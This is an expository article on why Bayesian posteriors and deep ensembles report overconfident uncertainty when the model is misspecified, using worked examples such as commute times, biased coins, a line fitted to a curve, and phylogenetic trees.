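# Overconfidence of Bayesian posteriors and ensembles when every candidate model is wrong

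## What a misspecified model is and what uncertainty estimates report

In statistics and machine learning, a model is a set of candidate descriptions of how some data came about. A straight-line model of house prices, for instance, contains one candidate for every slope and intercept. Finite data rarely single out one candidate, and two common methods use the remaining variation to estimate uncertainty. Bayesian inference assigns each candidate a probability and measures how much the probable ones differ. An ensemble method trains several candidates separately on the same task and measures how much their predictions differ. Both methods measure disagreement only among the candidates, so if every candidate leaves out the mechanism that produced the data, they can all agree closely on a wrong answer.

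Statisticians call such a set of candidates misspecified. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a model as correctly specified if the data follow its distribution p(·; θ*) for some parameter value θ*, and misspecified if no such value exists. Suppose a colleague cycles to work in 20 minutes on dry days and takes a 50-minute bus on wet ones. An analyst who has the list of times, but not the weather, fits a bell curve to them. A bell curve has only one peak, so no choice of centre and width can reproduce times that cluster around both 20 and 50 minutes.

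### From a prior to a spread of predictions

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, the probability each candidate has before the data come in. The likelihood is the probability that a candidate gives to the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the result, after rescaling so that everything adds up to one, is the posterior:

π(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) · p(y; θ)

Suppose it rains at random on half of all days in a town. A forecaster who does not know this considers two candidates, rain on 60% of days and rain on 70%, and starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of 70%. It then rains on 50 of the next 100 days. The probability of that record is (0.24/0.21)^50, or about 794, times as high under the 60% candidate as under the 70% candidate. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of 60%.

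To make predictions, one draws many parameter values from the posterior, runs each through the model and collects the outputs. White, Bandy and Portone (2026) call the distribution of these outputs the posterior pushforward in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*. A 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the outputs and, given the prior and the model, contains the quantity with 95% probability. In the commute example, the analyst assumes a scatter of 5 minutes around an unknown average and has a nearly flat prior. If 100 trips average 35 minutes, the interval for the average trip runs from 34 to 36 minutes.

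Ensembles produce a spread differently, by training several models separately. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed the standard recipe, which uses several neural networks, five by default. Each network starts from its own random weights and is trained on the whole training set in its own random order. For a numerical target, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble's forecast is the equal-weight mixture of these predictions. The older practice of training each network on a random resample of the data did worse in the paper's experiments; a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

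Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is read as uncertainty because many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. Networks that start with different weights should reach the same prediction where the data determine the answer, but they can differ elsewhere. In a small test with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembling helped most away from the observed points. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence that their prediction is correct. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for expensive engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

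### Randomness, ignorance and the error that is neither

Any prediction contains two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process behind it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give heads and tails equal probability in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but the toss stays uncertain until the coin lands.

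They also show why the averaged prediction is not enough. The averaged chance of heads is 1/2 both when every possible bias of a coin is equally probable and when the coin is certainly fair. Only the spread among candidates distinguishes complete ignorance of the coin's bias from complete knowledge of it.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, treat posterior samples and ensemble members as one device, a distribution over predictive distributions. For numerical predictions the usual bookkeeping is

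total variance = average of the candidates' own variances + variance of the candidates' means

where practitioners read the first term on the right as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. An example from White and colleagues shows what the sum can leave out. Their data are a sine wave plus noise with standard deviation 0.4; their model is a straight line with exactly that noise level. With 15, then 50, then 250 data points, the band of posterior lines tightens around a single line. In the formula, the noise term stays at 0.4² = 0.16 and the disagreement term heads for zero. The gap between the line and the wave, which is most of what is wrong, appears in neither term.

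### Coverage and calibration

A credible interval describes the candidate models, whereas coverage describes how a procedure performs over many data sets. In *Silent coverage failures in rare-event searches*, a study of experiments that look for new particles, Pagano (2026) states the usual requirement that a 90% interval contain the true value in at least 90% of repeated experiments, whatever that value is. Bayesian credible intervals have their stated coverage when the model is correct and there is enough data, under the usual technical conditions. Jewson points out that this no longer holds when the model is misspecified.

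For probability forecasts, the corresponding property is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and long-run frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days in the long run. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. For example, a forecaster who gives the town's long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

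Both are usually averages, so they can hide large differences between cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case. A method can reach 90% coverage across all patients but fall far below that for patients like her.

### Why misspecification is the normal case

Realizability is the assumption that the true distribution is among the candidates. A detective's list of suspects satisfies it if the culprit is on the list. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, the assumption is that the prior gives some probability to the process that generates the observations. The essay argues that this assumption fails for such agents because an agent smaller than its environment cannot hold an exact model of that environment.

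Working statisticians reach the same conclusion on more practical grounds. Jewson writes that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule are "almost never satisfied in practice". Nobody has time to state the infinitely many probability judgements that a full prior contains, and large observational data sets are hard to model correctly. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, allows for rare exceptions such as computer simulations, where somebody wrote the data-generating process.

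Even a very flexible neural network may still have this problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that for very flexible methods, the best candidate is near enough to the truth that uncertainty about the model class "essentially disappears", provided the other assumptions hold, including that the data source does not change. Jiménez and colleagues agree that the gap between the truth and the best candidate vanishes for such networks, but they argue that finite training data and regularization, which keeps a network from fitting noise, can still cause errors. Both can pull the trained networks away from the truth in the same direction, even when the truth is in the set of candidates. Their view seems the better guide to practice, because the spread comes from the functions that training actually reaches, and these may be a small part of what the architecture could express.

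José Bernardo and Adrian Smith introduced the standard terms in 1994, using M for the list of models. In Yao's account, a problem is M-closed if the true process is on the list. It is M-complete if a true model exists off the list but the analyst still uses the list because it is easier to compute with or to communicate. It is M-open if the true process is off the list and the analyst cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or ideas. Jewson uses "M-open" more loosely, for any Bayesian updating with a model that the analyst knows to be misspecified.

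### Why more data cures a bad prior and not a wrong likelihood

The rainy town shows the difference. The forecaster's prior favoured the worse candidate by 99 to 1, and 100 days of weather overturned it. After 200 days, 100 of them wet, the odds in favour of the 60% candidate are above 6,000 to 1. The data outweigh the prior because the prior contributes one fixed term to the log of the posterior, while each new day adds another likelihood term.

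But the true frequency is 50%, and no run of weather will bring it in. A candidate missing from the list has prior probability zero, and zero times anything is zero. What the extra days do is sort the wrong candidates by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-probability a candidate loses against the true distribution on data from the true distribution:

KL = average of [log g(y) − log p(y; θ)], with y drawn from the true distribution g

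In this town, the 60% candidate's loss is 0.020 a day and the 70% candidate's is 0.087. The candidate with the smallest loss is the pseudo-true parameter, and the posterior concentrates on it under the conditions of the convergence theorems. Jewson concludes that, for models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence decreases with sample size, but more data generally does not reduce the effect of a misspecified model. However, some errors in the likelihood are harmless for some questions. For example, the bell curve describes the commute poorly but still gives the correct average of 35 minutes.

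*Embedded Agency* notes that even without realizability, a Bayesian forecast's total log-probability never trails any candidate's by more than the negative logarithm of that candidate's prior probability. For a candidate with a 1% prior, the limit is 4.6 units, whether the forecasts cover 200 days or two million. This guarantee is only relative, so the forecast can still be bad if every candidate is bad. The essay also lists other possible failures, including uncalibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates of something as simple as a mean.

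### Three ways to be overconfident

An interval can be too narrow for the quantity it estimates, that quantity can be far from the truth, or someone can use the estimate where there were no data. Jiménez and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty along roughly similar lines, into estimation, model and distributional uncertainty. These problems have different remedies, which the following steps cover in turn.

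In the commute example, the interval is too narrow. Times of 20 and 50 minutes in equal shares have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, but the analyst assumed 5. The average of 100 trips therefore has a standard error of 1.5 minutes, not the 0.5 the model implies, and the 95% interval of plus or minus one minute contains the true average in only about 49% of repetitions. Coverage stays at that level with more trips because the interval and the real sampling error shrink at the same rate. *The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (2026) shows the same pattern in data that scatter 1.3 times as widely as the model assumes. The standard interval keeps shrinking, but its coverage remains wrong.

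Tripling the width of that interval makes it valid for the average trip, at 35 minutes plus or minus three, but the estimate is still 15 minutes too short for the bus. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the pseudo-true parameter the actual target of fitting under misspecification, and adds that this can be dangerous if the scientific parameter was something else. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) make the same complaint about economics in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*. The literature supplies valid intervals for pseudo-true values but leaves open how, if at all, those values bear on the original question.

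Pagano describes a detector that loses a fixed fraction of the signal, while the analysis assumes that it loses none. The data look exactly like those from an intact detector and a weaker signal, so the model can fit perfectly while the interval misses the true signal strength. The sandwich covariance, a large-sample covariance that stays correct when the model is wrong, does not restore coverage here because the interval has the wrong centre. The model is not misspecified by Jewson's definition, since it includes the distribution of the data, although at the wrong signal strength. Pagano still counts it as misspecified, which is sensible when the aim is to estimate the true signal strength.

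*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example of prediction at an input with no training data. Inputs are 0 or 1, and all training data are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label at input 1, and the task is to predict that label. A million training examples give no information about the hidden bit, while one label observed at input 1 reveals it. Young uses this example to challenge the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. The uncertainty about the label at input 1 comes entirely from ignorance, not randomness, yet more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

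An exact Bayesian calculation that includes both values of the hidden bit among its candidates gives even odds at input 1 however large the training set grows, so it is not overconfident here. If we remove every candidate with the bit at 0, the spread at input 1 drops to zero, while the fit to the training data remains exactly as good.

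## Where the posterior settles when no candidate is true

With enough independent observations, most posteriors concentrate around the pseudo-true parameter, as the forecaster's does in the rainy town. R. H. Berk studied this in 1966, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) lists his paper as an early investigation of the problem. The core of the argument needs only Bayes' rule and the law of large numbers.

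### Why the probability moves to one candidate

Take two candidates, a and b, and n independent observations from the true distribution g. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes

log posterior odds of a over b = log prior odds + Σ log [p(yᵢ; a) / p(yᵢ; b)]

Each observation adds one term to the sum. Write KL(a) for the divergence of candidate a from g. Averaged over data from g, a term equals KL(b) − KL(a), because the part that involves g is the same in both divergences and cancels. By the law of large numbers, the whole sum is close to n times this difference, so roughly

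posterior odds ≈ prior odds × exp(n · [KL(b) − KL(a)])

In the town, a dry day adds 0.29 to the log odds in favour of 60% over 70%, and a wet day subtracts 0.15. The average day adds 0.067. Over n days, the daily variations around this average add up to about 0.22 times the square root of n. The total change in the log odds is 6.7, give or take 2.2, after 100 days, and 668, give or take 22, after 10,000 days. Because the average change grows in proportion to n and the variation only with its square root, the posterior eventually settles on the better candidate.

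The formula holds even if neither candidate is true. The odds depend only on the difference between the two divergences, so they would not change if both divergences were larger by the same amount. Odds of e^668 to 1 show that 60% describes the weather better than 70% does, but not how well 60% describes it.

A model with a continuous parameter has infinitely many candidates, and Bayes' rule compares whole regions of them. It helps to measure every candidate against the pseudo-true parameter θ*, using the likelihood ratio

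Rₙ(θ) = Π p(yᵢ; θ) / p(yᵢ; θ*)

The posterior probability of a region is the prior-weighted total of Rₙ inside the region, divided by the total over all candidates. If a candidate's divergence exceeds the minimum by δ, its ratio shrinks roughly like exp(−nδ). The ratio shrinks more slowly for candidates whose excess is below some smaller number ε. If the prior gives these closer candidates any probability, they eventually make up most of the total, and the share of candidates with an excess of δ or more falls roughly like exp(−n(δ − ε)). Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, made this argument into a theorem that also covers models with infinitely many parameters, such as a regression curve of unspecified shape.

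They also derived how fast the posterior tightens. In a smooth model with finitely many parameters, its distance from θ* shrinks like 1/√n, as in a correct model. The posterior can tighten faster when the truth lies beyond the edge of the model. In one of their examples, the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but the model allows only means of 1 or more. The pseudo-true mean is 1, and the posterior converges to it at the rate 1/n. With 100 observations and a flat prior, about 95% of the posterior lies between 1 and 1.03. If the model had allowed any mean, including the true value of 0, the 95% interval would have been about 0.4 wide, more than ten times as wide.

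Analysts often replace the exact posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute. A common method, variational Bayes, searches a simple family of distributions for the one nearest to the posterior. Wang and Blei, in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that this approximation centres on the same candidate as the exact posterior, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

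### The conditions for concentration

The argument above is incomplete because the law of large numbers applies to each candidate separately, and among infinitely many distant candidates some may always happen to fit the current sample well. Ramamoorthi and colleagues give examples in which the posterior fails to concentrate even though the prior puts probability on candidates with nearly minimal divergence. A theorem that guarantees concentration must therefore assume a limit on how rich the model is.

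Kleijn and van der Vaart impose such a limit along with several other conditions:

- The observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- Some candidate attains the smallest divergence, and that divergence is finite. In particular, this candidate cannot rule out anything that actually occurs.
- The prior gives enough probability to candidates that are nearly as good as the best one.
- A limited number of sets covers the remaining candidates, and the data can distinguish each whole set from the best candidate.
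- For every candidate θ, the ratio p(y; θ)/p(y; θ*) has a finite average over data from the true distribution.

The last two conditions are harder to satisfy when the model is wrong. In a correct model, p(y; θ*) is the true density, so the average ratio can never exceed 1, but in a misspecified model it can exceed 1 or even be infinite. For example, if an analyst fits normal curves of fixed width to data with much heavier tails, such as those of a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rare extreme observations make the average ratio infinite for every candidate except the best. To limit the richness of a correct model, it is enough to count candidates by an ordinary distance between distributions, but Kleijn and van der Vaart show that this distance is not always suitable when the model is wrong.

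These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the heavy-tailed example with a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve around the sample average, and it still concentrates around the true mean. Some models meet the stronger requirements automatically. If every mixture of two candidates is itself a candidate, the average ratio never exceeds 1 and there is only one closest distribution. Bell curves with different centres do not have this property, since a mixture of one centred at 20 minutes and one centred at 50 has two peaks. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) describe their conditions for smooth models with finitely many parameters as comparable to those for a correct model.

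More than one candidate can be closest to the truth. If the true mean is 0 and the model allows only means of at most −1 or at least 1, then −1 and 1 tie. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that the posterior then concentrates near the set of tied candidates, but their theorem does not determine how the probability divides between them. Candidates can also tie because they differ only where no data can occur, as with the two values of Young's hidden bit. Observations cannot separate such candidates, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

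All of these results describe the limit of infinite data, and a real data set may be far from it. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, report that Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found cases where the posterior under a misspecified model did not concentrate near the pseudo-true parameter as expected.

### What "closest" means

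KL divergence measures loss in log-probability, and this determines which features of the data a wrong model gets right. For bell curves of fixed width, the closest candidate has the correct mean, so the commute model got the average right. Wu and Martin note that the same holds for the exponential family, a large class of standard distributions.

A different likelihood can lead to a different answer. Suppose the colleague cycles on 60% of days, so that the true average is 32 minutes and the median is 20. One analyst fits a bell curve, and another fits a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails. With enough trips, the first analyst reports the mean of 32 minutes and the second reports the median of 20, both with almost no remaining uncertainty.

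In regression, this often does no harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a model that assumes normally distributed errors can recover the true curve even when the real errors have another distribution. The curve must be among the candidates, and the real errors must average zero and not have overly heavy tails. If the model assumes Laplace errors, the real errors must have a median of zero instead of a mean of zero, and there is no condition on their tails.

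KL divergence is also sensitive to rare events. Jewson explains that the loss −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a candidate incurs a very large loss when it gives almost no probability to something that happens. If one commute in 100 took 500 minutes because of snow, the centre of the closest bell curve would move from 35 minutes to almost 40. That is the correct average, but it describes the ordinary trips less well.

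### The width of the posterior

For a correct model, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem describes the posterior in large samples. It approaches a bell curve, and its credible intervals have the coverage they are supposed to have. The 2012 paper by Kleijn and van der Vaart extends the first part to misspecified models and shows that the second part fails. To see why, consider two quantities, both evaluated at θ*:

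H = average curvature of −log p(y; θ)

J = variance of the slope of log p(y; θ)

The averages are over data from the true distribution, and H and J are matrices when there are several parameters. Near its peak, the log-likelihood of n observations is approximately a parabola with curvature nH. Exponentiating a parabola gives a bell curve, so the posterior is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹/n. It is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the candidate that gives the observed data the highest probability.

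This estimate would move if the analyst collected a new data set. At the peak, the slopes from all the observations add up to zero. At θ*, they only average zero over infinitely many observations, so in a finite sample they leave a small remainder with variance J/n. The peak has to shift by H⁻¹ times this remainder to cancel it. The two covariances are therefore

posterior: H⁻¹ / n

estimate over repeated data sets: H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

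The second expression is the sandwich covariance, with J between two copies of H⁻¹. The two expressions agree when the model is correct, because H then equals J, but they generally differ when it is wrong, because the posterior's width comes from the curvature of one log-likelihood and doesn't reflect the variation from one data set to the next. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, states that when the true model is unknown, the sandwich covariance is the lower limit on the covariance of any unbiased estimate of θ* in regular problems. A narrower posterior therefore implies more precision than such an estimate could have.

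With a single parameter, the intervals are too narrow if the ratio J/H is above 1 and too wide if it is below 1. The commute model has an assumed scatter of 5 minutes when the actual scatter is 15, so the ratio is 9 and the interval is a third of the right width. If the analyst had assumed a scatter of 30 minutes, the interval would be twice as wide as necessary and its coverage would be nearly 100%.

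A single model can have both problems. Suppose the analyst estimates the scatter as well as the average, again from 100 trips, each equally likely to take 20 or 50 minutes. The interval for the average is correct. The posterior standard deviation for the scatter is about 1.1 minutes, but the estimated scatter varies by only about 0.1 minutes between data sets, so its interval is about ten times too wide. The estimate varies so little because even a split of 45 trips to 55 gives a scatter of almost exactly 15 minutes.

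With heavy-tailed data, the same model's interval for the scatter is too narrow, whereas with light tails it is too wide. If the times followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, extreme trips would make the estimated scatter vary more from sample to sample. In large samples, the interval would then be half as wide as it should be and would contain the true scatter about 67% of the time instead of 95%. The interval for the average is right with either kind of tail. Wu and Martin warn that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level even when the pseudo-true parameter is the quantity of interest.

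The bell-curve approximation also becomes harder to guarantee as the number of parameters grows. Bochkina reviews a bound on its error that is small only if the number of observations is much larger than the cube of the number of parameters. Ten parameters would need many more than 1,000 observations, and a neural network with a million weights would need many more than 10¹⁸. The approximation may hold with less data, but this bound does not guarantee it for networks of realistic size.

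### A simulation of the loss of coverage

In *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models*, Chib, Shin and Simoni (2019) tested coverage in simulated data. They drew points from a line with intercept 1 and slope 1 and added skewed errors whose spread depended on the input. They estimated the slope twice, once with the intercept fixed at its true value and once at 0.5.

The only assumption their method makes about the errors is that they average zero at every input. For each candidate slope, it weights the data points as equally as this assumption allows and uses the product of the weights as the likelihood. With the intercept at 0.5, no slope can satisfy the assumption, so the model is misspecified. The researchers calculated a pseudo-true slope of 1.004 from 5 million simulated points. This is so close to the true slope that an interval missing one would usually miss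 the other.

The share of 90% credible intervals that covered their target was as follows:

| Observations | Correct intercept | Wrong intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 91% | 86% |
| 1,000 | about 90% | 80% |

Each figure comes from only 100 simulated data sets and has a standard error of three to four percentage points. The 80% is clearly below 90%, but the 86% could be below it by chance, and the drop from 86% to 80% could also be chance. In theory, coverage for a fixed model settles at some wrong level, so these numbers are weak evidence of a continuing decline. Chib and colleagues also note that coverage can be above the nominal level, depending on the true process and on how wrong the model is.

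### Fitting a straight line to a curve

An interval with the correct width can still be centred in the wrong place. Suppose the inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is x² plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 0.1. An analyst who knows the noise level fits a straight line, giving every line the same prior weight.

Kleijn and van der Vaart's regression result shows that, with bell-shaped errors, the closest line is the one with the smallest mean squared distance from the true curve over the inputs. Its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The line must also equal the curve's average height, 1/3, at the average input, 1/2. The fit therefore tends to the line x − 1/6.

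The posterior for the height of the line at an input x is a bell curve with a standard deviation of approximately

0.1 × √(1 + 12(x − 0.5)²) / √n

The table compares this with the error of the limiting line, in the middle of the data and at an input well outside them.

| | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True curve | 0.25 | 4 |
| Limiting line | 0.333 | 1.833 |
| Error | 0.083 | 2.17 |
| Posterior standard deviation, n = 100 | 0.01 | 0.053 |
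| Posterior standard deviation, n = 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0053 |
| Sandwich standard deviation, n = 10,000 | 0.00125 | 0.0072 |

At x = 0.5, the error is about 8 posterior standard deviations with 100 observations and 83 with 10,000, because the additional data reduce the posterior standard deviation by nine tenths but barely reduce the error.

The spread is about five times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0.5, because a small uncertainty about the slope has a larger effect on predictions farther from the data. But the error is 26 times as large. The spread is calculated as if the relationship stays straight, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the relationship bends.

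The sandwich covariance is larger than the posterior's because the gap between line and curve acts like extra noise. A new data set has different inputs, and so different gaps, which makes the fitted line move more than the known noise alone would. The known noise has variance 0.01, and the squared gap averages 1/180, or about 0.0056, over the inputs. At x = 0.5 with 10,000 observations, the gaps raise the fitted line's standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.00125. The line's error is still 67 times the larger standard deviation there, and 300 times the corresponding one at x = 2.

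Estimating the noise level leads to nearly the same outcome. The estimate tends to 0.125 instead of 0.1 because the model can only account for the gap as noise. The posterior standard deviation at x = 0.5 then matches the sandwich value, but the centre of the interval does not change.

The line crosses the curve at about x = 0.21 and x = 0.79, and near these points the interval contains the true curve. Averaged over inputs between 0 and 1, a 95% interval from the original model covers the true curve about a fifth of the time with 100 observations and about 2% of the time with 10,000. An interval for a new outcome does much better because it includes the noise. It extends about 0.2 on either side of the line, enough to make up for most of the gap between the line and the curve, and with plenty of data it covers about 88% of new outcomes from the same range of inputs. At x = 2, it covers almost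 none. A test on new data from the original range would therefore show a moderate shortfall in coverage and give little warning of the failure at x = 2.

The closest line also depends on the range of the inputs. If the inputs ran evenly from 0 to 2, the fit would tend to 2x − 2/3. The error at x = 2 would fall from 2.17 to 0.67, while the error at x = 1 would double from 0.17 to 0.33. With a correct model, the choice of inputs affects only how precisely the data determine the answer. Here, two analysts who study the same curve over different ranges would each become certain of a different line.

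## Comparing several models that are all wrong

Analysts often have several models of the same data and want to know how far to trust each one. Bayes' rule treats whole models just as it treats the candidates inside one model:

P(model | y) ∝ P(model) · p(y | model)

The last factor, the marginal likelihood, is the average of the model's likelihood over its prior. The Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and it equals their posterior odds if the models start out equally probable.

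In practice, these probabilities are often close to 0 or 1. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) describes it as folklore among expert Bayesians that one model gets nearly all the probability even when the models predict new data about equally well. This can happen even if two models are equally far from the truth, because the log posterior odds favour neither model on average but their random variation still grows with the square root of the sample size.

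### A fair coin and two biased models

Suppose the forecaster in the rainy town had considered 40% and 60% instead of 60% and 70%. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, study this problem as a coin toss. The coin is fair, one model has a 0.4 probability of heads, the other has 0.6, and the two start with equal probability. After some number of tosses,

odds of 0.6 over 0.4 = (0.6/0.4)^(heads − tails) = 1.5^(heads − tails)

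Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. A difference of 11 gives odds of 86 to 1, and a difference of 12 gives 130 to 1. Both models' probabilities therefore stay between 1% and 99% only if the difference is at most 11 in either direction. After an even number of tosses the difference is also even, so it must be one of the 11 even values from −10 to 10. With 1,000 tosses, these correspond to 495 to 505 heads.

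There are 11 such outcomes however many times the coin is tossed, while the range of likely outcomes keeps widening. The standard deviation of the lead grows from 32 after 1,000 tosses to 1,000 after a million, so the chance of getting one of the 11 falls from 27.2% to 0.88%. In every other outcome, one model gets more than 99% of the posterior probability. Each model is favored equally often, although a fair coin gives no reason to prefer either.

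### When one model is slightly better

Exact ties are rare, so Yang and Zhu also compare 0.42 with 0.6. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth, and its posterior probability approaches 1 as the number of tosses grows, but they conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". After 1,000 tosses, the log odds favour the 0.42 model by 7.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5. The worse model gets a posterior probability above 99% if there are at least 517 heads, which happens in 14.8% of data sets. The chance of such strong support stays above 1% from 36 tosses up to 11,611.

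Comparing 0.40 with 0.42 gives a very different result. The difference in KL divergence is the same as before, because 0.40 and 0.60 are equally far from a fair coin, and the average log odds after 1,000 tosses are again 7.4 in favour of 0.42. But the standard deviation is only 1.3. The two models give nearly the same probability to every toss, so a lucky run hardly changes their odds, and the worse model almost never comes out ahead. The comparison is now stable, but it gives near-certainty to a model that is wrong by eight percentage points.

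### Three kinds of behaviour in large data sets

Yang and Zhu classify how a model's posterior probability behaves when two models are equally good and the amount of data grows without limit.

In the behaviour they label "good", each model's posterior probability settles on one sensible value. This requires models that are identical or that overlap around the best-fitting parameter. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and one model allows any probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 while the other allows any between 0 and 1. With uniform priors inside each model, the narrower model ends up with a posterior probability of 5/6.

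In "bad" behaviour, a model's posterior probability varies from one data set to the next, however large the data sets are. This happens when different models make the same predictions at their best-fitting parameters. In Yang and Zhu's example, a balance has random measurement errors but no bias. One model assumes a negative bias of unknown size and the other a positive one, so the best-fitting bias in both is zero. If both models assume the correct scatter, the posterior probability of either is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of the two gets more than 99% in 2% of data sets. If they assume a third of the real scatter, as the commute model did, that share rises to about 44%.

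The fair coin is a case of "ugly" behaviour, in which a model's probability goes to 0 in some data sets and to 1 in others. This happens when the models are equally wrong and their best-fitting versions make different predictions, even if the models have free parameters. For example, if the data have a standard deviation of 1, a model with the standard deviation fixed at 2 and a model with it fixed at about 0.62 are equally wrong. The probability of one of them eventually goes to 1, even though both can fit the mean exactly.

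### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian analyses sometimes give wrong phylogenetic trees probabilities near 100%. A phylogenetic tree shows the order in which species split from common ancestors, and biologists infer it from DNA using a model of how sequences change. The first Bayesian calculation of such a tree, in 1996, gave one tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. Values near 100% have since become so common that many authors print only the lower ones. Some of these values must be wrong, because the same species can yield conflicting trees, each with very high probability, when researchers switch from DNA to protein sequences or change the evolutionary model.

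In one simulation, four species split from a single point, so none of the three trees that pair them up is correct. The simulated sites changed at different rates, but the analysis assumed a common rate. As a result, the best-fitting version of each tree contains a short inner branch that does not exist, and the three trees are equally wrong but make different predictions. One tree received more than 99% of the posterior probability in 8% of data sets with the shortest sequences and in 97% of those with the longest.

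In a second simulation, which is closer to real research, one tree was correct and had a very short inner branch. The analysis contained the same mistake about the rates. Each row of the table summarizes 1,000 simulated data sets.

| DNA sites | Correct tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

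Increasing the number of sites from 1,000 to 10,000 made strong support for a wrong tree about four times as common. A researcher who saw the probabilities become more extreme with more data would have had no reason to suspect this.

The simulations show that a wrong evolutionary model can produce spurious certainty, but they don't show how much of the certainty in published trees has this cause. Another possible explanation is that neighbouring sites depend on each other, so a sequence contains less information than the analysis assumes. Yang and Zhu reply that this dependence should make the problem worst in protein-coding genes, but non-coding DNA gives more extreme probabilities.

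They also consider the defence that Bayes' rule is working correctly and the user is at fault for leaving out the true model. Adding the true model does solve the artificial cases. Some biologists have proposed giving prior probability to trees in which several species split at once, which is like adding 0.5 to the list of coins. But such splits may be biologically implausible, and the results become extremely sensitive to the prior. In an M-open problem, the analyst also cannot add the true model.

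### What makes the probabilities extreme

Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log Bayes factor varies between data sets when an analyst compares two linear regressions. When both models assume the same known noise variance σ²,

variance of log Bayes factor = r · D/σ² + r² · U/2

Here r is the true noise variance divided by σ². D is the squared difference between the two models' best-fitting predictions, summed over all data points. U is the number of degrees of freedom, roughly the adjustable coefficients, that the models do not share. The variance is large when the models' best approximations to the truth differ greatly, when each model has many coefficients that the other lacks, or when both underestimate the noise.

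Suppose an outcome depends on two uncorrelated inputs, and one model includes only the first while the other includes only the second. Each input contributes a standard deviation of 0.5 to the outcome, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 data points. With weak priors, D is 50 and U is 2, so the log Bayes factor averages zero with a standard deviation of 7.1. One model gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in about half of all data sets. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 2 but the models still assume 1, this happens in nearly three quarters of data sets.

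The models' distance from the truth does not appear in the formula. It matters only indirectly, because models that are far from the truth can be farther from each other. In the two coin comparisons, for example, 0.40 and 0.60 are equally wrong, but only 0.60 makes the comparison with 0.42 unstable. This also complicates the common advice to compare a few very different models to capture the full uncertainty. Oelrich and colleagues think this works if many intermediate models fill the gaps, but that a handful of widely separated models will probably give overconfident results. In a 2024 blog post with the same title as their paper, Andrew Gelman writes that he is usually satisfied with ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous parameters. For separate models, he prefers other ways to combine predictions, such as stacking, which chooses the weights by predictive performance. He considers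 the lack of a theory covering both cases an open problem, since any continuous model can be divided into separate ones.

Posterior model probabilities can be unstable with real data. In macroeconomics, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters compared their widely used model of seven economic time series with eight variants, each of which fixed some parameters. One variant received a probability of 0.99 and the base model received 0.01, but Smets and Wouters continued to use the base model. Oelrich and colleagues later repeated the comparison on 1,000 imitation data sets, made by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of them, one model received a probability above 0.99, but five different models did so across the resamples.

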